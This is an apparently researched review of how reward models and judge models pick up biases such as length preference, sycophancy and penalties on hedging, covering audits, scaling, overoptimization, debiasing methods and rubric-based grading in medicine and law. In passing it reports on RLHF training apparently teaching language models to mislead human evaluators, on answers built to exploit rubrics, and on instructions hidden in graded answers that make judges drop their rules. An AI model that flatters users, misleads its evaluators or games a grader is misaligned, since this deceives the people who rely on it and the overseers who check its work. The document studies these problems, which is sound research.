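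A feature such as length gets weight when it helps predict these choices. Suppose the longer answer is also the better one in 75% of pairs, and labelers pick the better answer 80% of the time, whatever its length. The longer answer then wins 65% of comparisons. A reward model that can detect only length predicts best by adding ln(65/35), or 0.62, to the longer answer's score. A model that can also detect quality adds 1.39 to the better answer's score and nothing for length, because length doesn't improve the prediction once quality is known.

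Now suppose the labelers also like long answers, so the better answer wins 90% of the time when it is longer but only 60% when it is shorter. The crude model adds 1.24 for length. The model that can detect quality adds 1.30 for quality and still adds 0.90 for length. The more capable model no longer rewards length as a proxy for quality, but it still rewards length because the labelers prefer long answers.

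If labelers never break a rule, no finite weight on that rule minimizes the reward model's loss. Suppose exactly one answer in every pair has a link, and labelers always choose it. A bonus of 2 for links gives a loss of 0.13 and a bonus of 5 gives 0.007, so training keeps raising the bonus until something stops it.

### An audit of five reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested four strong recent reward models and an older one based on DeBERTa. Three of the recent models come from the same training pipeline, Skywork-Reward-V2, but start from different language models.

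| Reward model | Accuracy, concise correct answer | Accuracy, wordy correct answer | Agreement with user's wrong answer | Accuracy lost when correct answer is hedged | Spread across answer positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 63% | 9.4 points | 22.3 points |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 43% | 30.6 points | 9.8 points |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 24% | 23.1 points | 5.4 points |
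| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 31% | 27.1 points | 4.5 points |
| Allen AI, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 58% | 22.6 points | 8.3 points |

The first two columns come from grade-school math problems, where the model had to score a correct answer above an incorrect one. The concise correct answers averaged 171 words, the wordy correct answers 477 and the incorrect answers 184. DeBERTa beat chance only when the correct answer was also the longer one, so it was mostly responding to length. The four newer models made more mistakes when the correct answer was wordy. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues suggest that such efforts can overcorrect. The direction of the length bias also depends on the task, since the Skywork Llama model's scores still rose with length on the more varied prompts of the benchmark RewardBench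 2.

The researchers measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, by adding a wrong answer to the user's message. They counted only questions that the reward model got right without the added answer. The models still agreed with the user between 24% and 63% of the time.

One test of overconfidence added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the beginning of an answer. The reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points when they compared a hedged correct answer with a direct wrong one. An ideal model would favor the hedged answer when both were wrong, but the Skywork Llama model did so on only 0.7% of the math questions.

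The last column shows how much accuracy varied with the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice list, averaged over four datasets. DeBERTa favored the last option, while the newer models tended to favor the first over the last. All five models' scores also depended slightly on whether an answer resembled the writing of a particular language model. The average correlation was about 0.1, but for some language models it was between 0.2 and 0.4. Reward models may have learned the styles of the systems that wrote the answers in their training data.

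### General habits and memorized exceptions

In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) looked at how such habits form during training. They trained a reward model with 1 billion parameters on each of 25 subsets of the same data, with each comparison missing from five of the subsets. They counted a person's choice as memorized if the model predicted it much better when that comparison was in the training data.

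The data came from two collections of conversations between people and chatbots, PRISM (57,900 comparisons) and Community Alignment (137,000). On comparisons it hadn't seen, the model tended to favor longer answers and answers that complied with the request. When people had chosen a short answer or a refusal, the model often predicted the choice correctly only if it had trained on that comparison. Sagawa and colleagues described a similar pattern in large image networks, which relied on a misleading feature and memorized the exceptions.

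The conflict cases in a preference dataset may therefore do less to prevent shortcuts than one would expect from their number. A labeler who correctly chooses a short answer provides evidence against the length shortcut, but the model can memorize that choice as an exception and still apply the shortcut to new prompts. Verhoeven and colleagues trained for three passes to study memorization, although held-out accuracy was best after one, so a model trained in the ordinary way might memorize fewer exceptions.

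The model also memorized comparisons that people had decided by a wide margin more than it memorized close ones. This follows from the loss, which keeps falling as the scores of an easy pair move further apart.

### Guidelines, raters and datasets

Researchers can trace only some of these biases to a source. WebGPT's reward model learned to give more weight to support from cited sources than to independently checked truth because its guideline told labelers to judge support. In PRISM and Community Alignment, people rated answers to their own prompts by how much they liked them. A bias toward length in those datasets is more likely to come from the raters' taste, or from longer answers often being better, than from a written rule.

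Other patterns come from how researchers assembled a dataset. The answers in PRISM came from 21 language models, and which model wrote an answer best predicted what the reward model memorized. In Community Alignment, the reward model did much worse on new comparisons from people with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these people had joined in a second round of recruitment, and Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in their English or their topics that would explain the result.

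A labeler can also introduce a bias that the guideline warns against. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's Gemma model chose between answers using Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. A reward model scored answers on separate written criteria and learned from Gemma's choices how much each criterion should count. It still gave sycophancy a positive weight. The written rule can't explain this, so the bias probably came from Gemma or from other qualities that accompany agreement.

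The source of most of the biases in the audit remains unknown. Fein and colleagues tested finished models and did not compare their biases with the instructions given to labelers. Hedged answers might score badly because a guideline asked for direct answers, because raters like confidence, or because the hedged answers in the data were worse. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia note in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) that deployed systems sometimes use proprietary reward models and data. When a company hasn't published its guideline, outsiders can't determine whether a bias came from it. A published guideline would help, but the best test would be to have people judge the same pairs of answers with and without the suspected rule, much as Parmar and colleagues did with a guideline's examples.

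### How labelers' agreement becomes reward

Shapira and colleagues show mathematically how a reward model can learn sycophancy from labelers. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the mistake. If labelers prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one with probability p, the log-odds of that preference are ln(p/(1 − p)). When the average of these log-odds over all such pairs is positive, agreeing answers earn more reward on average.

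The kind of answer labelers choose more often can still get less reward on average. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so blatantly false that it wins only 1% of the time. Labelers then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so agreeing answers get slightly less reward on average. Light training on this reward would make a model slightly less sycophantic. But if a developer generated many answers and kept the one with the highest score, it would usually be an agreeing one, because most agreeing answers still outscore the corrections.

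The exact result assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can represent any scores, and choices that fit the Bradley-Terry formula. If the choices don't fit the formula, agreement still earns more reward as long as the labelers' bias is large compared with the model's prediction error. A better fit makes this condition easier to meet, so the theory gives no reason to expect a more capable reward model to correct a bias that its labelers consistently show.

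The researchers also propose subtracting just enough reward from agreeing answers to keep training from making a model more sycophantic. This fix requires a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief, and they haven't tested it in training.

One set of experiments used factual questions combined with a user's mistaken belief or a challenge to a previous answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that didn't. The answers that agreed earned a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of many answers increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

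### Larger reward models

This share was similar for three public reward models with about 0.4 billion, 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. Shapira and colleagues conclude that using a larger public reward model doesn't by itself reduce the problem. However, the three models also differ in architecture, which could have hidden a benefit from size. The agreeing and correcting answers came from different instructions and may also have differed in tone, which could affect the scores.

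Two of the audit's models share a training pipeline and a model family, which makes comparing them cleaner. The Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters sided with mistaken users 24% of the time, and the one with 0.6 billion did so 43% of the time. The larger model also penalized hedging less and depended less on answer position. But it lost slightly more accuracy on wordy answers (13.9 points against 11.8), which would make sense if it had learned an overcorrection in the data at least as well as the smaller one did. Differences between model families can be just as large. The Llama-based Skywork model, also with 8 billion parameters, lost only 7.5 points.

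In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters on the same preference dataset, HelpSteer3, using the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, where surface features are a poor guide to quality, the smaller model was right 41.3% of the time and the larger one 49.8%. Guessing would score 50%, so the smaller model was probably following misleading cues. On the easy part, both scored about 91%. The larger model was also trained with a higher limit on text length, which may explain some of its advantage.

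These results suggest that larger reward models often depend less on surface features, which fits the earlier example of a model that detects quality giving less weight to length. The studies didn't measure how many of the labelers' mistakes the models repeat, since none identified which training labels were wrong. When Verhoeven and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with a model of 3 billion parameters instead of 1 billion, the larger model memorized slightly more and did little better on new comparisons.

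### When the labeler defines the truth

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the best-known study of reward-model size. It tests how far a developer can train a system against a reward model before the system's answers get worse. Measuring this with people would have been expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. This model labeled 100,000 comparisons, always choosing the answer it scored higher. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then learned from 90,000 of these labels.

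The researchers used each smaller model either to train a language model with 1.2 billion parameters or to pick the best of many answers. As this optimization increased, the gold score first rose and then fell. When picking the best answer, the gold score followed the formula

R = d × (α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from the system's usual ones. The coefficient α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly the gain disappears. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5. Halving β doubles both the peak score and the value of d at which it occurs.

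Larger reward models led to better gold scores, and the coefficients changed smoothly with size. More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, models of every size did little better than chance.

The labels in this experiment contain no errors, because Gao and colleagues defined the truth as whatever the gold model preferred. That model had learned from human preferences and may well have favored long or confident answers. A smaller model that copied those preferences would have scored better for it. If the same design were applied to the citation rule, it would treat a preference for links as correct, and a larger reward model would look more robust because it rewarded links more reliably. The study shows that larger models' imitation of their labeler holds up better under optimization, but it can't show whether they copy the labeler's mistakes.

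Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used the same design with a newer gold model of 70 billion parameters. Reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from up to 300,000 of its comparisons. The achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever was smaller. When the number of comparisons is the limit, squaring it, say from 1,000 to a million, raises the gain by only about 41%. The pattern also held when the researchers made the labels noisy, but this noise was random and most common when two answers were nearly equal in quality, so there was no rule behind it for the reward models to learn.

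The design would be relevant to labeling shortcuts with a small change. Researchers could add a length bonus to the gold model's labels and still judge the results by its original scores. OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments did use different sources for the training labels and the evaluation standard. In reward modeling, the strong students recovered only about 10% of the performance gap between their weak supervisors and strong models trained on ground-truth labels.

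### A study of misled humans and its re-examination

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system against a reward model based on people's preferences. If the reward model favors answers that merely look right, this training could teach the system to fool people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reported that this happened without anyone intending it. After RLHF, language models were better at convincing human evaluators that their answers to programming problems and questions about long stories were correct, but they were no more accurate.

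*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later re-examination in ICLR Blogposts, found serious problems in the study's code. In the story task, the reward model scored answers and arguments without seeing the story, so it could reward a plausible argument but couldn't check it. The language model being trained saw only a short excerpt from the start of each story, which in 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. It learned to choose the same option, A or B, about 98% of the time.

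The re-examination repeated one version of the story experiment with the full stories, a newer language model and some smaller changes. Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy had stayed near 50% in the original setup. With the shortened stories and the newer model, accuracy hardly improved. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return, so the change of model or one of the smaller changes must also have mattered.

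This reverses the result for one setting. Nobody has repeated the study with human evaluators. The programming experiments also remain largely untested, although about a third of their problem descriptions were cut short too. The original study's first author defended the missing information as part of the design, since human judges often lack full information. The critics agree that training on human feedback can create incentives to mislead people, but they doubt that this experiment shows how strong those incentives are in normal training.

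The dispute matters for studies of labeling shortcuts because a reward model can learn a target only if its input contains the relevant evidence. If the input leaves out the story, the model will reward plausibility, however capable it is and however careful the labelers were. Researchers could then mistake a fault in the experiment's setup for an effect of human error.

### Training against a known shortcut

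Once developers suspect a particular shortcut, they can change how the reward model learns. DynaCF does this with counterfactuals, which are versions of the preferred answer without a surface feature such as formatting, padding or stock phrases. During training, it measures how much removing the feature changes the score gap between the preferred and rejected answers. If the gap shrinks from 1.2 to 0.9, the comparison keeps 70% of its usual weight. If the rejected answer now scores higher, the weight can drop to the minimum of 10%.

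On the hard part of RM-Bench, this raised accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0% for the smaller Qwen3 model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for the larger one. Calculating the weights before training instead lowered the smaller model's score to 38.5%, because the model hadn't yet formed the habits that the check was supposed to find.

A company could use the same method by removing links from answers. But someone would have to decide that a link is a surface feature and not part of what makes an answer good. Giving suspicious comparisons less weight also doesn't correct their labels.

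Invariance methods train a reward model to give the same score when an irrelevant feature changes. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tested this with the length of math answers. Ordinary reward models' scores varied considerably with length and tended to fall for longer answers, while the new method's scores were more stable. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) planted flattering phrases in part of HelpSteer3, so that flattery predicted the preferred answer. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model generally did worst on natural examples, especially with many planted phrases. Both methods need a developer to know which feature to test.

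Fein and colleagues instead edit a reward model after training. They average its internal activations over wordy answers and over concise ones, subtract one average from the other, and remove the resulting direction from the activations before the model calculates a score. For the Allen AI model, accuracy on wordy correct answers rose from 56.2% to 75.5% and barely changed on concise ones. For DeBERTa, accuracy on wordy correct answers fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, because the model had little besides length to base its scores on. The correction can therefore help only when the model has also learned something about the target.

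The same technique didn't work for sycophancy, because it couldn't reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing some other loss. *From Constitutions to Control* more directly prevents undesirable behaviors from getting a positive weight, but this works only for behaviors that the model scores separately.

### When suppressing one bias strengthens another

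Removing one shortcut can make a system use another more. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model against the Skywork Llama reward model and subtracted points for every 100 tokens in an answer.

| | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
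| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who checked only that test and answer length would have considered the length penalty a success. Training without the penalty didn't change confidence or factual accuracy. The audit had found that this same reward model heavily penalizes hedged answers. Hedging also takes extra words, so a length penalty further favors answers that sound certain. *BA-DPO* (2026), which models each annotator's biases separately, similarly found that correcting for length left a second bias in place.

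Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem elsewhere, even if the true quality of each answer is known. The outcome also depends on which answers the system produces after training, and two systems that start out differently can respond to the same reward in opposite ways. They surveyed 30 published remedies and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out that the problem had moved.

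They recommend training at least two different starting models against the corrected reward, or using that reward to choose among the models' answers, and then measuring confidence and sycophancy as well as length and correctness. This method can only detect shifts toward biases that someone has thought to measure. It also needs a measure of correctness that doesn't come from the same labelers.

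## Judges that are given the written rule

A judge model that has the company's citation line in its prompt doesn't have to learn the rule from 1,000 marks. It can still go wrong by ignoring the rule and judging from a general impression, or by applying the rule to answers where the rule is wrong.

Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these failures. A judge that follows the citation line perfectly is right about whether answers are true 80% of the time, and so is a judge that ignores the line and checks facts with 80% accuracy. The company could tell them apart by editing answers. Adding a link should change the first judge's verdict, and correcting a false claim should usually change the second's. If neither edit changes a judge's verdicts, it isn't using links or truth.

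### Judges that don't apply the rule

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) ran this kind of test on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, each with its own criteria written by doctors. For 500 conversations, the language model Mistral-7B wrote one answer meant to satisfy a criterion and another meant to violate it. The judge, a small model called Qwen2.5-7B (7 billion parameters), reversed its verdict as expected in only 37.7% of the 493 usable pairs.

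The researchers also kept the answers fixed and reversed the criteria. The judge's verdict changed for 16.8% of answers written by Gemma and 32.2% of answers written by Llama.

Even a perfect judge might not reach 100% on these tests. Mistral-7B may not have written some of the violations it was supposed to, although the researchers checked the pairs. Reversing a criterion also doesn't always reverse the correct verdict. For example, an answer that never mentions doctors fails both "advises the patient to see a doctor" and "advises the patient not to see a doctor". Still, these flaws would have to be very common to explain most of the missing reversals.

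In another experiment, Bagaria and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdict from the criterion alone, without the answer or the conversation. After they corrected for the unequal numbers of passes and fails, it still did better than chance, with some scores above 0.8. They found a similar pattern on ResearchRubrics, a set of criteria for research questions.

This result is weaker evidence that the judge ignores answers, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Suppose half the criteria require an exact drug dose, which 20% of answers give, and the other half require clear language, which 80% of answers use. A classifier that always predicts "fail" for doses and "pass" for clarity will match the judge's verdict 80% of the time, even if the judge reads every answer and makes no mistakes. Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which is why they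 added the reversal tests.

They also write that limited model capacity doesn't explain their findings, but they tested only one small judge. Stronger judges seem to do better on the same benchmark. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade legal answers, reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians on 34 widely shared HealthBench criteria about as often as physicians agreed with one another. Nagl also reports that instructions hidden in the answer being graded can make judges abandon a rule. These attacks succeeded 56.9% of the time, on average, across several rubric-based graders.

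### Criteria that interfere with one another

A judge may also apply a criterion differently depending on what else is in the prompt. A HealthBench answer can have up to 32 criteria, and judging them all at once is cheaper than judging each separately. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared models' verdicts under the two methods, using at most ten criteria per answer. It also used ResearchQA, where judges score answers to scientific questions from 0 to 4 on each criterion.

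| Judge | HealthBench answers with every verdict unchanged | HealthBench verdicts unchanged | ResearchQA verdicts unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8B | 22% | 81.9% | 77.4% |
| Qwen3, 14B | 34% | 87.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3, 32B | 36% | 88.7% | 72.0% |

Random variation doesn't explain the changes, since the models gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when the researchers repeated a test with a different random seed. The first column looks worse than the second mainly because a single changed verdict makes the whole answer count as changed. If each of ten verdicts independently has an 88.7% chance of staying the same, all ten will stay the same only about 30% of the time.

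Larger models were more consistent on HealthBench but not on ResearchQA. To reduce the interference, the researchers trained each model to reason about a criterion in a long list as it would about that criterion alone. For the 8-billion-parameter model on ResearchQA, the share of answers with every verdict unchanged rose from 22% to 59%. The 32-billion-parameter model improved on ResearchQA but not on HealthBench.

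This training makes a judge more consistent but does not improve its rules. A judge that marks false answers "well supported" when it reads the citation line alone would learn to do so more reliably when that line is one of ten.

### When judges take the words literally

If a judge does apply the text it reads, the main problem becomes any gap between that text and the target. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) looks for such gaps in seven benchmarks with human labels. It compares language-model judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no reasoning. All the judges received the same 5,003 item-criterion pairs.

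Seven of the nine datasets mostly used ordered levels, such as 1 to 5. On all seven, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. The researchers then took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of these datasets, 84 in total. The three language-model judges repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of their 252 verdicts, or 96.0%. If their errors had been independent, the expected rate would have been about 50.3%, based on how often they gave the same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and label.

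Some of the answers counted as errors may not be mistakes. Of the 84 items, 72 came from datasets with several human raters, and the raters disagreed on 62 of those 72. A judge's answer that differs from the label on one of these 62 items may match the answer of a minority of the raters.

On many criteria, however, the judges differed from people in a consistent direction, usually by giving lower levels. The table compares how often individual raters matched the other raters with how often the judges (Jev and the three language models) matched the human label.

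| Criterion | Raters | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar in English learners' essays, where the top level means "native-like facility" | 50.4% | 0.4% to 19.0% |
| Whether a chatbot "discusses topics in depth" | 58.4% | 4.0% |
| Cohesion in the same essays, where the levels name devices such as transitional words | 45.3% | 35.8% to 44.6% |

The essay raters had been trained to score students in grades 8 to 12 who were learning English. They may have judged "some errors" by what is normal for such students, a standard missing from the text given to the judges. When Rao and Callison-Burch raised every essay score the judges gave by one level, the share that matched the labels rose from 13–30% to 47–60%, depending on the judge. So a large part of the disagreement was about how strict to be. The judges did best on cohesion, where the text named things they could look for.

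Top levels worded as absolutes caused a similar problem. In a set of answers to everyday questions, the highest level for factual accuracy was "entirely accurate". Human raters gave it to 50 of 120 answers, but Jev gave it to only 12 of 118. Rao and Callison-Burch quote two cases in which raters gave the top level to answers containing errors that the language-model judges pointed out. Here the judges followed the text more closely than people did. If the target is strict accuracy, the judges were right in those two cases. If the raters sensibly read "entirely accurate" as "accurate enough to rely on", the problem is the wording.

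People also filled gaps in the written rule. One criterion was whether a reply used a given fact well, but 18 replies had no fact to use. The raters marked the criterion as met for all 18, while Jev marked it as unmet for 16.

When judges from different companies make the same mistake, the cause may be the written rule, or it may be habits the judges learned from similar training data, such as a reluctance to give top marks. To find out which, Rao and Callison-Burch suggest giving the rule to untrained people. If those people were as strict as the judges, the rule would probably be leaving out something the raters knew. If they agreed with the raters, the judges would be the more likely cause.

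The explanation based on unwritten standards is still a hypothesis. The researchers developed it after seeing the errors. The judges also read the researchers' own versions of the criteria, while the raters had followed each benchmark's original instructions. A second model of Jev's type, Perplexity's Decider, is also an exception. It matched the essay labels 51.0% of the time in one format, almost as often as the raters matched each other (51.4%), and the researchers can't explain why.

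### What lawyers prefer and what their rubrics reward

In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers graded answers to 30 realistic legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers and was instructed to make them excellent, good or intermediate. For some tasks, the lawyers scored answers with a rubric written by other legal experts. For others, they used their own judgment to pick the better of two answers.

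The comparisons recovered the intended order of the three levels almost perfectly, with an average rank correlation of 0.908, while the rubric scores barely recovered it, at 0.150. A comparison also took less than half as long as scoring with the rubric. The gap in accuracy is much smaller for single judgments. Individual comparisons favored the higher level 66.9% of the time, and rubric scores did so 54.2% of the time. Combining many lawyers' judgments widens the gap, because a majority of seventeen independent lawyers who are each right 67% of the time would be right about 93% of the time.

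The same group of lawyers used both methods, so the rubrics are a more likely explanation for these results than the people applying them. On individual criteria, answers of different quality got the same number of points about three-quarters of the time. The rubrics may have covered the necessary content without measuring how well an answer handled it.

The lawyers may also have relied on a shortcut. The higher-quality answer was the longer one in 99.3% of their comparisons. In a follow-up, Yang and colleagues kept the excellent answers but replaced the weaker ones with new versions that were longer than the excellent answers. When the same lawyers judged these pairs, the excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. The longer versions might have contained more useful analysis, so this doesn't prove that the lawyers preferred length for its own sake. But it does make recovering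 the intended order weaker evidence of good judgment than it first appears.

The same caution applies to language models used as judges. The table shows how often each judge favored the answer from the higher quality level, counting ties in rubric scores as half.

| Judge | Comparing two answers | Using the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
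| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |

GPT-5.4-mini beat the larger GPT-5.4 at comparing answers, but it isn't necessarily the better judge of legal work. Surface features such as length and headings predicted its choices better than they predicted GPT-5.4's, and a judge that always chose the longer answer would have scored about 99%. With the rubric, GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than GPT-5.4-mini, while the larger Claude model did better than the smaller one.

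GPT-5.4's rubric scores show how a rule can hide a difference that a judge has detected. It gave intermediate, good and excellent answers an average of 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 positive points, which is the right order. But it also deducted an average of 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0 points for faults such as irrelevant material, leaving totals of 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. It ranked excellent answers above intermediate ones on 37% of the tasks with the deductions and 83% without them. Removing the deductions from the lawyers' scores raised this figure only from 57% to 63%, so the lawyers and the model seem to have applied the same penalties differently. Longer answers have more room for real faults, and the study doesn't establish whether GPT-5.4 was too strict or the lawyers too lenient.

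### Where the rules are silent

A rule can also fail by leaving a case undecided. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had three examiners and 26 language models grade the same 15 answers to a mock Thai bar exam. Each grader received the question, a reference answer and the official grading rules, which cover both the conclusion and the quality of the reasoning.

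Three of the answers reached the right conclusion without citing the section of law that was decisive in the model answer. The rules don't specify how serious this omission is. One examiner considered the reasoning unusable and gave the answers 1, 1 and 2 points out of 10. The other two examiners gave them between 6 and 8.

On average, 22 of the 26 models gave these three answers at least 5 points, which Akarajaradwong and colleagues count as agreeing with the majority. None consistently scored like the strict examiner, although GPT-5.4 Nano gave two of the answers 1 point or less. The three models that the researchers studied most closely always mentioned the missing section but usually called the reasoning "acceptable", so their scores were slightly below those of the lenient examiners.

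These answers aren't conflict cases, because nobody has established which reading is correct. A different panel of three examiners might have had a strict majority. The result is therefore weak evidence about the models' legal ability, but it shows a risk in choosing a judge by its agreement with people. A company that selects the judge closest to the average examiner will tend to reject one that takes a defensible minority view. The judges' agreement with one another could then make the rule look clearer than it is. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, was 0.77 for the three closely studied models and 0.36 for the examiners. Without the three disputed answers, it was 0.79 for the models and 0.73 for the examiners.

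Nagl's review also describes a test by Karp and colleagues, who gave a judge model the marking criteria and correct legal analysis for a Polish exam in public procurement law. The model awarded between 85 and 90 points out of 100 to three judgments written by language models. The official committee had no doubt about failing all three for fundamental errors, and gave them scores of 8 to 37. The criteria may have lacked a rule that such errors outweigh everything else, or the judge may have missed the errors. Nagl notes that nobody tested whether adding such a rule would have helped.

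More detailed rules can help. In *GradeLegal*, another study in the review, adding a sample solution and a grading scheme together greatly increased GPT-5's agreement with human graders on German law exams. But the same additions reduced GPT-5.1's agreement, so a newer model doesn't necessarily make better use of a written rule.

### Rewards built from written rules

Developers can also use a rubric to build a reward for training other models. *From Constitutions to Control* turned Anthropic's constitution for Claude into 329 criteria and used 89 of them in its experiments.

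The constitution supplied the criteria, but their weights came from a model's own rankings of the answers. Sycophancy could therefore earn a reward when Gemma 3 did the ranking, even though the constitution discourages it. The fitted weight for sycophancy was close to zero for Qwen3 and negative for GPT-OSS. All three models worked from the same constitution and criteria, so the difference must come from how they ranked or scored the answers. The models belong to different families, so we can't tell from these results whether size matters.

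A developer can at least see such a weight and change it. When the researchers penalized sycophancy, the trained models' ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it. The effect also held for kinds of text that weren't in the training data.

Leaving a feature out of the rubric offers a different kind of protection. The researchers asked models to recommend one of two jobs to a person, then altered the preference labels to increasingly favor gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models learned this bias and passed it on to the systems they trained, but rubric-based rewards passed on very little of it. The rubric had a criterion for treating similar people differently but none for which gender benefited, so no weight could directly favor stereotypical recommendations.

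This is a practical version of the mathematical result that a student learns only the part of its labeler's error that it can represent. If the company's rubric measured accuracy and clarity but not links, its reward model couldn't directly learn to favor links. It might still reward them indirectly through a criterion such as "appears well researched". The approach also loses useful information when the missing feature is relevant to the target, as good citations often are.

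### Finding and repairing bad rules

*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Amazon, tests the rubric itself. In one example, the rubric asks for "helpful, factual, and clear" answers. A judge using it might give a high score to a fluent reply that promises customers 60 days to return an item when the store allows only 30.

Their audit covers four questions:

- Are the criteria well written, so that each one measures a single thing that a judge can observe?
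- Do different judges reach the same verdicts when they use the rubric?
- Does the rubric help a judge predict which answers people prefer?
- Can an answer get a high score while violating the purpose of a criterion?

To answer the last question, one model writes answers meant to exploit a criterion, and a second model decides, without seeing the scores, whether each high-scoring answer is a real exploit. Roy and colleagues compared six ways of producing rubrics, and none was best on every measure. The rubrics that judges agreed on most weren't the hardest to exploit. Similarly, agreement between human labelers doesn't show that their guideline is right.

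They also tested two repairs. The first drops criteria that don't reliably favor the answers people preferred, which raised the accuracy of judges' predictions from 65.0% to 68.6%. The second rewrites criteria in response to successful exploits, for example by limiting when a criterion applies or capping the score of an answer with a certain fault. This reduced the rate of successful exploits from 46.4% to 36.0%, with almost no loss of agreement between judges.

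The first repair wouldn't help the company with the citation rule. Its labelers always favor answers with links, so a criterion that rewards links would look excellent. The second could help, because an attacker would soon produce a false answer with a link. But the model that checks for exploits would have to be told that the criterion was meant to reward truth. Given only the words "cites a source", it might accept the false answer.

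Nagl's recommendations for legal exams address this problem by having people define more of the purpose in advance. A rubric should give credit for sound arguments instead of one expected conclusion, and it should specify which errors are serious enough to fail an answer. Answers that take an unexpected approach should go to a human examiner. Nagl also recommends that examiners who correct a faulty rubric regrade every affected answer. The company would need to do the same with its 1,000 marks.

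### Weaker and stronger judges on the same disputed cases

A direct test of the effect of capability would give weaker and stronger judges a rule known to be wrong in certain cases, then count how often each judge follows it in those cases. None of the studies in this section did this, although two compared judges of different strength on disputed items.

The Thai bar study is the closest. The table shows the average score that models from three companies gave the three disputed answers. The strict examiner averaged 1.33, and the other two averaged 6.67 and 7.17.

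| Company | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Nano: 2.33 | GPT-5.4 Mini: 7.83 | GPT-5.4 Pro: 6.00 |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5: 4.83 | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 6.83 | Claude 4.7 Opus: 6.83 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite: 8.50 | Gemini 3 Flash: 6.17 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 5.83 |

The smallest models' averages ranged from 2.33 to 8.50, while the largest models' were all between 5.83 and 6.83. Some of the smaller models clearly misapplied the rules. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave all 15 answers in the study either 3.5 or 7.5 points, and GPT-5.4 Mini gave high marks for a correct conclusion even when it noted that the reasoning was wrong or incomplete. The larger models seem to have applied the rules more carefully and settled on similar readings. But with only three disputed answers and no agreed solution, these results can't show that the larger models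 were right more often.

Rao and Callison-Burch replaced their three language-model judges with more expensive models from the same companies. The expensive models repeated 94.8% of Jev's most confident errors, compared with 96.0% for the cheaper judges. Asking the cheaper judges to reason at greater length didn't lower their rate (97.2%). Two of the three expensive models were older than the ones they replaced, so price is an imperfect measure of capability here. Many of the repeated errors were also on items that people disagreed about.

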